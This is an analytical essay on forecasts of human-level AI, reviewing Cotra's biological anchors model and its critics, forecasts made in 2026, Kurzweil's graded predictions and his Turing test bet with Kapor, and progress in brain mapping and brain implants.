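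A simplified version of the arithmetic, using 10¹⁵ operations per second for the brain and the network, shows how far apart the anchors are:

| Anchor | Calculation | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10¹⁵ per second × 10⁹ seconds | 10²⁴ |
| Network with feedback every second | 10¹⁵ × 1 second × 22 trillion | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Network with feedback every hour | 10¹⁵ × 3,600 seconds × 22 trillion | 8 × 10³¹ |
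| Network with feedback every year | 10¹⁵ × 3 × 10⁷ seconds × 22 trillion | 7 × 10³⁵ |
| Evolution | about 10²⁵ per second for a billion years | about 10⁴¹ |

Cotra's own medians for the lifetime and neural network anchors are higher, because she expected machines to learn less efficiently than brains. She also used an anchor based on the amount of information in the human genome. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, she spread 90 percent of the probability over the anchors and kept 10 percent for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

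The economist David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020, and his main criticism, in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, was of this "ecumenical" approach. The anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, so the weights, which Cotra set by judgement, matter a great deal. In practice, though, the extremes roughly cancel out. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 review by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, reports that the date barely changes if you keep only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days.

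The model's estimated chance that transformative AI would be affordable was 10 percent by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) rounded her 2020 results to about 15 percent by 2036 and a median of about 2050. These are dates when someone could pay for the training, and building the AI would take longer.

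### One lifetime of computation

Developers have already passed the simple version of the lifetime anchor. A person has lived for 10⁹ seconds by about age 32, and if their brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, it has performed 10²⁴ operations by then. Ten thousand H100 chips running at half their peak speed can do that many in just over two days.

OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3 in 2020, or a third of a lifetime of brain computation. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵, or 20 lifetimes. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ for the largest version of Llama 3.1 in 2024. On Moravec's lower estimate of the brain's computing power, even GPT-3's training took three lifetimes' worth.

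None of these models could do everything that a 32-year-old scientist can, so a lifetime's worth of computation was not enough with the training methods of the time. But the estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second for the brain could still be right, because the brain may learn more from each operation than a language model does. There could also be a better training method that needs only 10²⁴ operations.

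Cotra's version of the anchor is harder to dismiss, because she put its median at about 10²⁸ operations with 2020 algorithms. To compare later models with that figure, we have to use effective compute, which also counts gains from algorithms that achieve more with each operation. John Crox, in *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), put the best models of late 2024 at about 10²⁷ effective operations, growing about twelvefold a year. At that rate, developers reached 10²⁸ in 2025. AI can't yet replace remote workers in general, so this anchor looks too low, though perhaps not by much, since AI now speeds up AI research.

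A lifetime may also be the wrong thing to count. Readers who discussed Cotra's 2022 update disagreed about how much of a brain's ability comes from learning. Some argued that a newborn's brain is like a network pre-trained by evolution. Others replied that the genome is tiny compared with the information in the brain's connections, so nearly all of that information must come from experience.

They also disagreed about whether people learn from less data than machines. A person encounters the equivalent of a few billion words or word fragments, while Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion. But one commenter estimated that the senses deliver about a million bits per second, or 10¹⁵ bits over a lifetime. By that count, a child gets more training data than a language model, and people seem to need less only if we leave out what they see and hear.

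### The 2022 revision

Two years after the original forecast, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI ten years earlier, to about 2040. She now put its probability at 15 percent by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050.

Her main reason was that she now thought a less capable model would be enough. In 2020 she thought a model would have to automate science in general. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research, because the resulting systems could then develop AI to automate the rest of science. Suppose people would need ten more years to build an AI scientist. If they first built AI systems that made their research ten times as fast, the same work would take one year.

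The lower bar also reduced the amount of training she thought necessary. She had expected that a transformative model would need to learn new skills quickly, and that it would acquire this ability through exercises that each last as long as a person takes to learn a skill. An AI that writes and tests machine-learning code gets results much sooner, so she gave more weight to short horizons.

One reader objected that computing power limits AI research at least as much as labour does, so automating the researchers wouldn't make the work ten times as fast.

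In the revision, Cotra also counted an advance in training methods as a reason for later dates. In 2020 she had assumed that a network a thousand times larger needs about 250 times as much training data. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that it should get a thousand times as much, which helped developers train better models with the same computing power. But Cotra had fixed the size of her network by comparison with the brain, and a network of that size now needed more data.

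Some readers found this backwards. If the target is a level of performance, a more efficient way to reach it should bring the date forward. It would push the date back only if the machine had to be as large as a brain, which nobody has shown.

### "The trick that never works"

The best-known attack on the method is *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI-safety writer who founded the discussion site LessWrong. The piece consists mostly of imaginary conversations with forecasters. In the first, set in 1988, Hans Moravec predicts strong AI in about 2010 because he expects computers to match the brain by then.

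Yudkowsky's main argument is that a brain and an AI use computation so differently that the amount one needs is very weak evidence of how much the other needs. He compares computation to electricity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would use that figure to predict when human-level AI will arrive. Engineers could supply a computer with that much power long before anyone knew how to turn it into thought. He thinks the same is true of 10¹⁵ operations per second.

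He accepts that human-level AI will probably come eventually, since brains show that it is possible. But he thinks people can almost never predict when a new technology will arrive until it is about two years away, if then. Some people foresaw nuclear weapons, for example, but not that they would arrive in 1945. He also expected researchers to find new methods that would make Cotra's calculation irrelevant, so he thought 2050 was too late.

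Cotra's defenders replied that she was trying to bound the date rather than pinpoint it. If existing methods would work with enough computing power, a better method could only make AI arrive sooner. Her forecast is then a rough upper limit on the date, which is compatible with Yudkowsky's expectation of new methods. But this holds only if existing methods would work at some affordable scale. If they needed far more computing power than the anchors allow, AI could arrive later, which is why Cotra reserved 10 percent of her probability for that case.

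Another defence, in a comment under the original announcement, compares Cotra's framework to a climate model. Modelling the causes of climate change and arguing about the inputs is a better way to forecast it than extending a chart of past temperatures. Anyone who disagrees with her inputs can change them, and one reader who did got a median of around 2030. A sceptic can answer that if the framework gives 2030 or 2050 depending on who uses it, the date comes from the user's opinions, not from biology.

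Open Philanthropy's imaginary representative in the dialogue also points out that the method would have given a date near 2050 if used years earlier. This did not impress Yudkowsky. *Bio Anchors*, a copy of Alexander's 2022 essay, paraphrases him as expecting that two years before the end of the world, somebody will publish another biological estimate that puts AI thirty years away.

The joke works for forecasts in general but describes Cotra's poorly, since her median was thirty years away in 2020 and eighteen in 2022. New methods also haven't replaced the old ones so far. The 2026 review finds that AI has improved mainly through more computing and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra assumed. The biggest change came in 2024, when developers began letting models use more computation on each answer, but Alexander doesn't think this is the kind of breakthrough Yudkowsky expected. Yudkowsky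 was still right that 2050 was probably too late, though not for the reason he gave.

### How the inputs held up

Cotra was fairly accurate about spending and hardware prices, which were hard to predict in 2020. Her largest error was about algorithmic progress, the input she had studied least. She assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30 percent more efficient each year, but according to Epoch AI's data, efficiency has roughly tripled each year.

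Cotra relied mainly on Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown's study of programs that classify photographs. Matching AlexNet, a landmark program, took 44 times less computing in 2019 than in 2012, so the requirement halved every 16 months. She chose a slower rate because researchers could directly optimize for such a narrow test, whereas nobody had yet trained a transformative model. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on difficult tasks, where much room for improvement remains, than on easy ones like matching AlexNet.

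The effect on the date is easy to check with a simplified calculation. The training compute for GPT-3 was about 10²³ operations, and in Alexander's description the forecast has to cross about twelve powers of ten from there. With constant growth in effective compute, the possible dates are:

| Source of the growth rate | Yearly growth | Years for twelve powers of ten | Date, starting in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
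| Older forecasting model, according to Crox | 2.5-fold | 30 | 2050 |
| Cotra's inputs, according to the 2026 review | 3.6-fold | 22 | 2042 |
| The same, with only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3-fold | 13 | 2033 |
| Epoch AI's measurements | 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |

Correcting the assumption about algorithmic progress alone brings the date forward by nine years. As with Kurzweil's forecast, the brain estimate affects the date much less than the growth rate does. If the brain does ten times as much computation as Cotra assumed, training a network of that size takes about 63 times as much compute, because a larger network also needs more data. At the measured growth rate, developers make up that difference in less than two years.

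The older model in the first row is by Tom Davidson, who extended Cotra's framework in 2023 by letting AI speed up its own development. He forecast full automation of the economy in about 2040. Alexander writes that Epoch AI's figures move this date to 2030, but by Crox's calculation, those figures alone move it only to late 2034.

The rest comes from a different way of setting the target. Crox assumed that AI could already automate 2.5 percent of AI research tasks in 2024, and used Davidson's estimate that going from 1 to 100 percent takes about a million times more effective compute. This reduced the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ effective operations to 2 × 10³². Together, the two changes gave a date of late 2028. Crox's headline date of about 2030 is the mean across his scenarios, which range from 2026 to 2035. Crox admits that evidence for the 2.5 percent figure is hard to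 find. But the calculation no longer depends much on biology, because he started from what AI can do now.

Some of Cotra's critics identified the weak point early. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that her elaborate model amounted mostly to an assumption that Moore's law would continue. He mentioned almost in passing that her forecast of algorithmic progress came from a single paper on image classifiers. Alexander thinks he was wrong about Moore's law but right that one or two uncertain inputs could decide the result. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI-safety organization, said in 2022 that Cotra should have used a range of growth rates instead of single values. If she had, she would probably have given dates around 2030 more than a 10 percent chance.

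Alexander also argues that events have ruled out the shortest horizon, since AI can already do tasks that take people hours and is still not human-level. But the length of the tasks a model can do isn't the same as the horizon used to train it. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next word, with immediate feedback, yet they can do work that takes a person hours. That supports Cotra's 2022 view that short-horizon training can achieve a lot.

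### Forecasts in late 2026

Most forecasters no longer start with the brain. The AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario, extends trends in what AI systems do for their developers. Its first milestone is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), director Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

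In August 2026 the AI Futures Project described a simple version of its method. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at AI companies twice as productive, that the gain (the productivity multiple minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in about May 2028.

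The result depends heavily on how much AI helps today. Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold speed-up, which would bring the date forward to about September 2027. Kokotajlo's lowest plausible figure, 1.04, would push it back to spring 2030. The project's researchers also used company revenue and the length of tasks AI can complete, and all three methods gave similar dates. They found this somewhat encouraging but acknowledged they might have chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views.

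Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their forecasts on 10 November, after METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Before the update, even Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, gave it only a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029.

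They calculate that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August they judged that the world was moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. The two assessments use different measures, but such a large change within three months shows how much the forecast depends on a single report about one company, from which much of the evidence was removed.

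Others are more cautious about the same evidence. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little below 50 percent. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a serious possibility. Cotra, now at METR, said some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). She also said the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

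Broader groups of forecasters give later dates. In April and May 2026, before METR's report, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent forecasting records). The institute's researchers think recent benchmark results show that the median expert substantially underestimates progress. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers even earlier, in late 2023.

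Metaculus, a public forecasting site, hosts forecasts for two kinds of general AI. The weaker kind must pass a simple Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn a video game, among other tasks. The stronger kind must pass a two-hour Turing test, write programs, answer expert questions and assemble a complicated model car. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander forecasts a 25 percent chance by 2027 and a 75 percent chance by 2045.

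| Forecast | Milestone | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | A computer passes the Turing test | None stated | 2029 |
| Kurzweil | The Singularity | None stated | 2045 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, including the model car | None | October 2032 |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI can do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs | None stated | 2034 (median) |
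| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Science continues without major disruption | 2047 (50 percent chance) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job | It happens before 2100 | 2047 (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | The same | 2050 (median) |
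| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |

Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, 2029, was very unusual in 2005, but is now later than some forecasts and earlier than others. Some of the disagreement in the table comes from different definitions of human-level AI. An AI could replace every researcher at an AI company years before it can do every mainly non-physical job better than nine out of ten professionals. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed had to consider physical work too.

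The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that development proceeds as fast as is technically feasible, so a government that stopped large training runs wouldn't prove them wrong. One reader had earlier criticized Cotra's 2022 update because her model also left out events that would interrupt AI research. Chip factories cost billions of dollars and are easy for governments to find and regulate. If regulation delayed AI by twenty years, the reader argued, a forecast that ignored it would have left out one of the most important influences on the date.

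Of these forecasts, only Kurzweil's 2045 is about AI exceeding all humans combined. The others compare AI with one person, professionals in a given job or a team of researchers. The recent prediction closest to Kurzweil's is by Paul Christiano, an AI-safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster progress within a year or two, which could soon lead to billions of AI agents that are better than the best humans at almost everything and think much faster.

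If that happened, the agents would presumably outperform humanity at most intellectual work, but he doesn't predict it by comparing machines with brains. It might not even require 10²⁶ calculations per second. An H100 running a small language model can handle about 300 conversations at once, so the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 could have handled almost five billion. But such small models are far from outperforming the best humans.

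## How accurate have the predictions been so far?

Kurzweil judged 86 percent of his predictions for 2009 to be right. Volunteers rated the same predictions true or mostly true 42 percent of the time. For his 2019 predictions, the figure was 24 percent. Both sets come from his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and many are about everyday technology. The 2045 forecast depends more directly on three other steps: human-level AI by 2029, working models of the brain in the 2020s, and tiny robots that link brains to computers in the 2030s.

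### Kurzweil's own score

In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil graded 147 predictions for 2009. He found 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. He called a prediction "essentially correct" if it would probably come true within the next year or two. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* gives an earlier tally by Kurzweil of 108 predictions, with 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, a combined 94 percent.

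His grades often depend on reading his predictions loosely. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewelry. He marked this correct because people carried phones in their pockets and clipped iPods to their sleeves, and he cited a line of jackets with up to 24 pockets for gadgets. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He counted the printer on the desk to get close to a dozen, and he expected to pass that number soon by counting each processor core as a separate computer.

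Some of Kurzweil's readings of his own predictions are fair. His prediction that most portable computers would lack keyboards was, in full, about devices that make phone calls, give directions and monitor the body, and plenty of those had no alphabetic keyboard by 2009. Critics rejected it because laptops have keyboards.

The effect of lateness is clearest in Kurzweil's prediction that a top supercomputer would reach 20 petaflops (2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second) by 2009. IBM's Sequoia reached that speed in 2012, so Kurzweil could say he was three years off. But in late 2010 the fastest machine was almost eight times slower than he had predicted for 2009. Both descriptions are accurate because a short delay in exponential growth is also a large shortfall, and a forecaster can choose which to report.

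Counting late predictions as correct explains only a small part of his high score, though. If the 12 "essentially correct" predictions are counted as wrong, he still gets 78 percent. He and his critics disagree mostly about what the predictions meant and how widespread a technology had to be for a prediction to count as correct.

### The volunteers' score

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted people other than Kurzweil to grade the predictions for 2009, so he split them into 172 statements and asked for volunteers on LessWrong and a Reddit forum about the future. Eighteen people offered and nine did the grading. As he describes in *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*, each grader received the statements in random order and graded as many as they liked on a five-point scale: true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or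 false. A second group, on the volunteering site Youtopia, graded the statements separately.

*Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) gives the results for both groups. Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 34 volunteers and 105 statements about 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* lists the percentages.

| Who graded | Statements | True or mostly true | Partly true or undecided | False or mostly false |
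|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, for 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, for 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers, for 2009 | 171 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, for 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

For the first assessment, Armstrong allowed two extra years, so a prediction for 2009 could come true as late as 2011. He told volunteers to consider whether someone in 1999 who believed the prediction could have profited from it, and not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt. Obvious predictions were not penalized, so "Computers will get faster" would have counted as true.

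The nine volunteers produced 531 grades, about three per statement. One of them graded all 172 statements, almost a third of the total, but giving every volunteer equal weight barely changed the result. The difference between the groups' grades was larger. One possible reason is that the Youtopia group was not told to judge each statement separately, so its volunteers may have graded a true statement lower because a false one was next to it.

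A bigger weakness is that nobody knows how hard the predictions were. One forecast was counted as two predictions, that intelligent roads are in use for long-distance travel and that local roads are still mostly conventional. A volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half marks even though he was wrong on the main point. Splitting forecasts this way can also hurt his score. If he wrongly expects a device to be popular and then describes four things people do with it, he can lose five points for one mistake.

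Grading whole passages would avoid this but would be much harsher. If a passage makes three independent claims, each with a 60 percent chance of being right, all three will be right only 22 percent of the time.

The volunteers may also have got facts wrong. Readers of the results suggested that ordinary people often don't know how far a new technology has spread, and that Kurzweil tends to overestimate it. The volunteers also weren't a random sample, and some statements were hard to grade. When Armstrong recruited for the second round in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, a reader quoted a prediction about how much of people's employment would consist of their own learning, and asked what Kurzweil meant.

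Even so, the 86 percent figure is not believable. Some of the failures don't depend on exact wording. Alex Knapp's review at Forbes found most of the 2009 predictions wrong, and The New Atlantis singles out one of them. Kurzweil had expected cheaper computing to bring continued economic expansion, with prices falling outside the computer industry too, but the United States was in a severe recession for the first half of 2009.

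Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself. He argued that even 30 percent accuracy was far better than chance, because the predictions were specific and most specific statements about the future are false. That is plausible, but he had no figure for how many would come true by chance. It would be better to compare Kurzweil's record with other people's predictions from 1999, or with how many of his predictions ordinary readers would have accepted at the time.

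### What can gadgets show about 2045?

The scores are most useful as a check on Kurzweil's timing. His accuracy fell from 42 percent for predictions ten years ahead to 24 percent for those twenty years ahead, as you would expect if technology is falling further and further behind his schedule. Computing prices have also moved further from his formula over time. But the two sets of predictions covered different subjects, so the difference between their scores doesn't measure how fast his accuracy declines.

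If he is right about what will happen but everything takes twice as long as he expects, his predictions for 2009 would come true around 2019, those for 2019 around 2039, and his 2005 forecast for 2045 in 2085. If he is instead always ten years too early, the 2045 forecast would come true in 2055. We can't tell from the scores which of these is right, if either, because nobody has regraded the old predictions often enough to see when each came true.

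Accuracy has also varied with the kind of prediction. All five of the 2019 statements that every volunteer called false were about virtual reality and remote touch. One was that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected through displays worn on the eyes. A reader who returned to Armstrong's results about a decade after the 2009 deadline thought that Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software. Speech recognition and translation apps had arrived, though late. In a book from the 1980s, he had predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997.

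If that pattern holds, it supports his forecasts of what AI will do more than his forecast that people will merge with AI, which depends on hardware inside the body. It provides very little evidence about whether one machine will match all human brains. Many of the 1999 predictions rest on the same assumption about cheap computing, so the 172 statements amount to far fewer than 172 separate tests of it. The predictions, such as the failed one about video glasses, also don't test whether more computing power will lead to intelligence.

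### The bet on 2029

Kurzweil's most precise commitment is a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. In 2002 they put up $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet, and the money will go to a charity of the winner's choice.

Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules. In each trial, three judges hold text conversations with four candidates, one computer and three people. Each conversation lasts two hours, so every judge spends eight hours on the interviews. The computer then has to pass two tests:

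1. At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
2. Each judge ranks the candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or exceed the median rank of at least two of the three people.

The second test is harder than it looks. If a machine imitated people perfectly, the judges could only rank the candidates at random. If each judge then named the lowest-ranked candidate as the computer, the machine would pass both tests in a single trial only 9 times in 16, or 56 percent of the time. A session has at least three trials, but Kurzweil and Kapor did not specify how many the computer must pass. If it had to pass three out of three, even a perfect imitator would fail more than 80 percent of the time.

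A committee of three would have to settle this. Kurzweil and Kapor each fill one seat, and those two members choose the third. The committee also appoints the judges and writes the detailed procedure. The rules exclude anyone whose intelligence a machine has enhanced, including by using an external computer. People who have never had such help may be hard to recruit by 2029, so the committee may have to reconsider who counts as human.

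### Have language models already passed?

Jones and Bergen ran a simpler version for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). A judge chatted by text with a person and an AI system at the same time, for five minutes in total, and then said which was the person. The 284 participants, a mix of students and people recruited online, played 1,023 games. Some models received only a basic explanation of the game. Others also received a "persona", instructions to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang.

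The experiment later appeared in a scientific journal as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). For that version, Jones and Bergen recruited another 205 people and extended the conversations to fifteen minutes. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports the results of both rounds, including those for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s used as a baseline.

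| System | Persona | Length of game | How often judges took it for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 5 minutes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 | yes | 5 minutes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | no | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | no | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o | no | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 | yes | 15 minutes | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 | yes | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | no | 15 minutes | 17% |

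A score of 50 percent means judges could not tell the machine from the person. GPT-4.5 scored higher, so judges picked it as the human more often than they picked the actual human. Tripling the length of the conversations did not help judges identify Llama, which scored 56 percent in both rounds. GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.5, but it was a different model facing different judges, so the longer conversations may not be the reason.

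These results would not win the bet. Judges had fifteen minutes to split between two conversations, whereas the bet gives them two hours with each candidate, and most spent the time on small talk. The students did slightly better than the online participants, perhaps because they could ask about life on campus. This suggests that judges who prepare their questions would do better than either group. Kapor's side has a say in choosing the judges and would presumably want people who know how language models fail. A model would also have to stay consistent about an invented life for two hours, which Jones and Bergen did not test.

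The models' success depended heavily on the persona, which people had written. Bergen concluded that the models can appear human but are less able to work out how to do so. That matters less for the bet, because its rules let the computer invent a history and don't forbid its designers from giving it one.

Kurzweil could have claimed an easier success in 2014, when the organizers of a contest announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he instead found the program lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass.

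The bet runs until the end of 2029. Kurzweil can ask for an earlier official session if he raises the money, but the foundation doesn't have to run more than two before the final one. Forecasters on Metaculus mostly expect him to win. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), a question posted there, stood at 85 percent in October 2025. On a related question about a long test with well-informed, adversarial judges, the median date was May 2029, less than eight months before the bet ends.

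Winning the bet would mean less than Kurzweil and Kapor expected in 2002. They treated the test as a measure of human-level intelligence, but the judges tended to choose whoever made typing errors or didn't know things. "Increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness," Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. To pass, a system that can prove new theorems would have to hide that ability. If it failed because a judge caught it contradicting itself about its invented childhood, Kapor would win the bet even though the machine was better at mathematics than the people taking part.

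Kurzweil has already prepared a defence in case he narrowly loses his bet. In a film he made about the Singularity, an AI called Ramona fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He argues that he would then lose the money but that his view of the future would be "essentially correct", because his critics think he is wrong by decades or centuries. That is reasonable for the Turing test, but it would be hard to apply to the 2045 prediction without a limit on how late it could come true and still count as correct.

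### The reverse-engineered brain

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil predicted that researchers would have effective models of human intelligence, based on the brain, by the mid-2020s. They are still far from that. In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many.

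Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammalian brains in detail. In 2024, Harvard and Google scientists published a map of a cubic millimetre of human cortex, with 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses. In 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of a similar volume of mouse cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. The human fragment is roughly a millionth of a brain, and its images take up 1,400 terabytes. At that resolution, images of a whole human brain would take up more than a billion terabytes.

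Kurzweil expected brain data to double every year, but complete brain maps have grown far more slowly. They grew from the worm's 302 neurons in 1986 to the fly's 139,255 in 2024, which is about nine doublings in 38 years, or one every 4.3 years. A map of a human brain would require another 19 doublings. Researchers would complete it shortly after 2100 at the past pace, or in about 2043 at one doubling a year. Two maps are too few to establish a trend, and automated image analysis has recently made the work much faster, but both dates are well after the mid-2020s.

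Simulations have improved too. Using the fly's wiring map and very simple model neurons, researchers predicted which cells would respond when a fly tastes sugar or water, and experiments on real flies confirmed most of the predictions. In November 2025, a team including the Allen Institute used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a mouse's cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Nobody claims that the simulation thinks like a mouse, and the team built it from general data about mouse brains instead of a map of one animal.

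This prediction was clearly wrong, but that weakens the 2029 forecast very little, because AI developers have built their software another way. It weakens the merger claim more, since connecting artificial neurons to real ones requires knowing what the real ones are doing.

### Robots in the brain

Kurzweil's robots are not due until the 2030s, so we can't judge that prediction yet. Existing brain implants are much larger and do much less. Neuralink, the best-known company in the field, uses a surgical robot to insert 64 fine threads with 1,024 electrodes, or one electrode for every 84 million neurons in the brain. Its first patient received the implant in January 2024, and by early 2026 about twenty people had one.

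These implants mostly read signals from the brain, letting paralysed people move a cursor or type. Similar devices turn attempted speech into words. Neuralink reported that its first patient controlled a cursor at up to 8 bits per second, a little below the 10 that Meister and Zheng estimate for human behaviour in general. This is a great help to someone who cannot move, but it restores an ordinary ability. Extending a mind a millionfold would also require sending detailed signals into the brain in a form it can use as thought.

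Some electronic devices can already reach the brain through blood vessels. Synchron threads a mesh tube with 16 electrodes through a vein in the neck to a large vein beside the motor cortex, which avoids opening the skull. Kurzweil's robots would have to travel through capillaries, which are about as wide as a single blood cell. The closest thing to them came from Deblina Sarkar's group at MIT in November 2025. The researchers attached microscopic electronic devices to immune cells and injected them into the blood of mice. The cells carried the devices to an inflamed part of the brain, where the researchers powered them with near-infrared light to stimulate nearby neurons.

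The devices can't compute, communicate with one another or connect to the internet, and the group has not yet tested them in people. Neuralink took about eight years from its founding to its first human implant, using a type of electrode that scientists already understood. On that schedule, a human trial of something like the MIT devices could happen in the 2030s. A network of billions of robots that healthy people choose to put in their brains would require several more inventions and enough safety data to persuade regulators.

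### Older forecasts of human-level AI

In 1993 Vernor Vinge, the novelist who popularized the word "singularity", wrote that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. Like Kurzweil, he relied largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. His thirty years ended in 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4, which was not superhuman in any general sense.

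A defender could say that the "means" existed by then, since the chips and training methods of 2023 led to today's systems. On that reading, the forecast would be almost impossible to refute, because any later success would prove that the means had already existed. Vinge also gave a wider range that is easier to check, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. About four years of that range remain.

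*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found that more than a third put it 15 to 25 years away. The paper distinguished dates from plans, which claim that a particular method will work if somebody tries it. Kurzweil's forecast contains both, and his date could still turn out right even though developers didn't follow his plan.

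Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts predicted much the same dates, was wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a mistake in how they had built and read a spreadsheet, and they agreed with her. The correction removes one reason to dismiss experts' predictions, but it doesn't show that experts predict accurately, since most of the dates they collected were still in the future.

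*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five cases in detail, including Kurzweil's 1999 book. The oldest was the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the field of AI got its name. The organizers were among the world's best-informed people on the subject, and they thought ten scientists could make a significant advance on problems such as language and abstract reasoning in one summer.

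In 2002 Kurzweil bet that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and he has kept that date with three years left. Forecasters who always put human-level AI twenty years away never have to admit a mistake. Kurzweil agreed rules with Kapor that let a committee decide whether he was right about the Turing test, but he has no such agreement with anyone about 2045.
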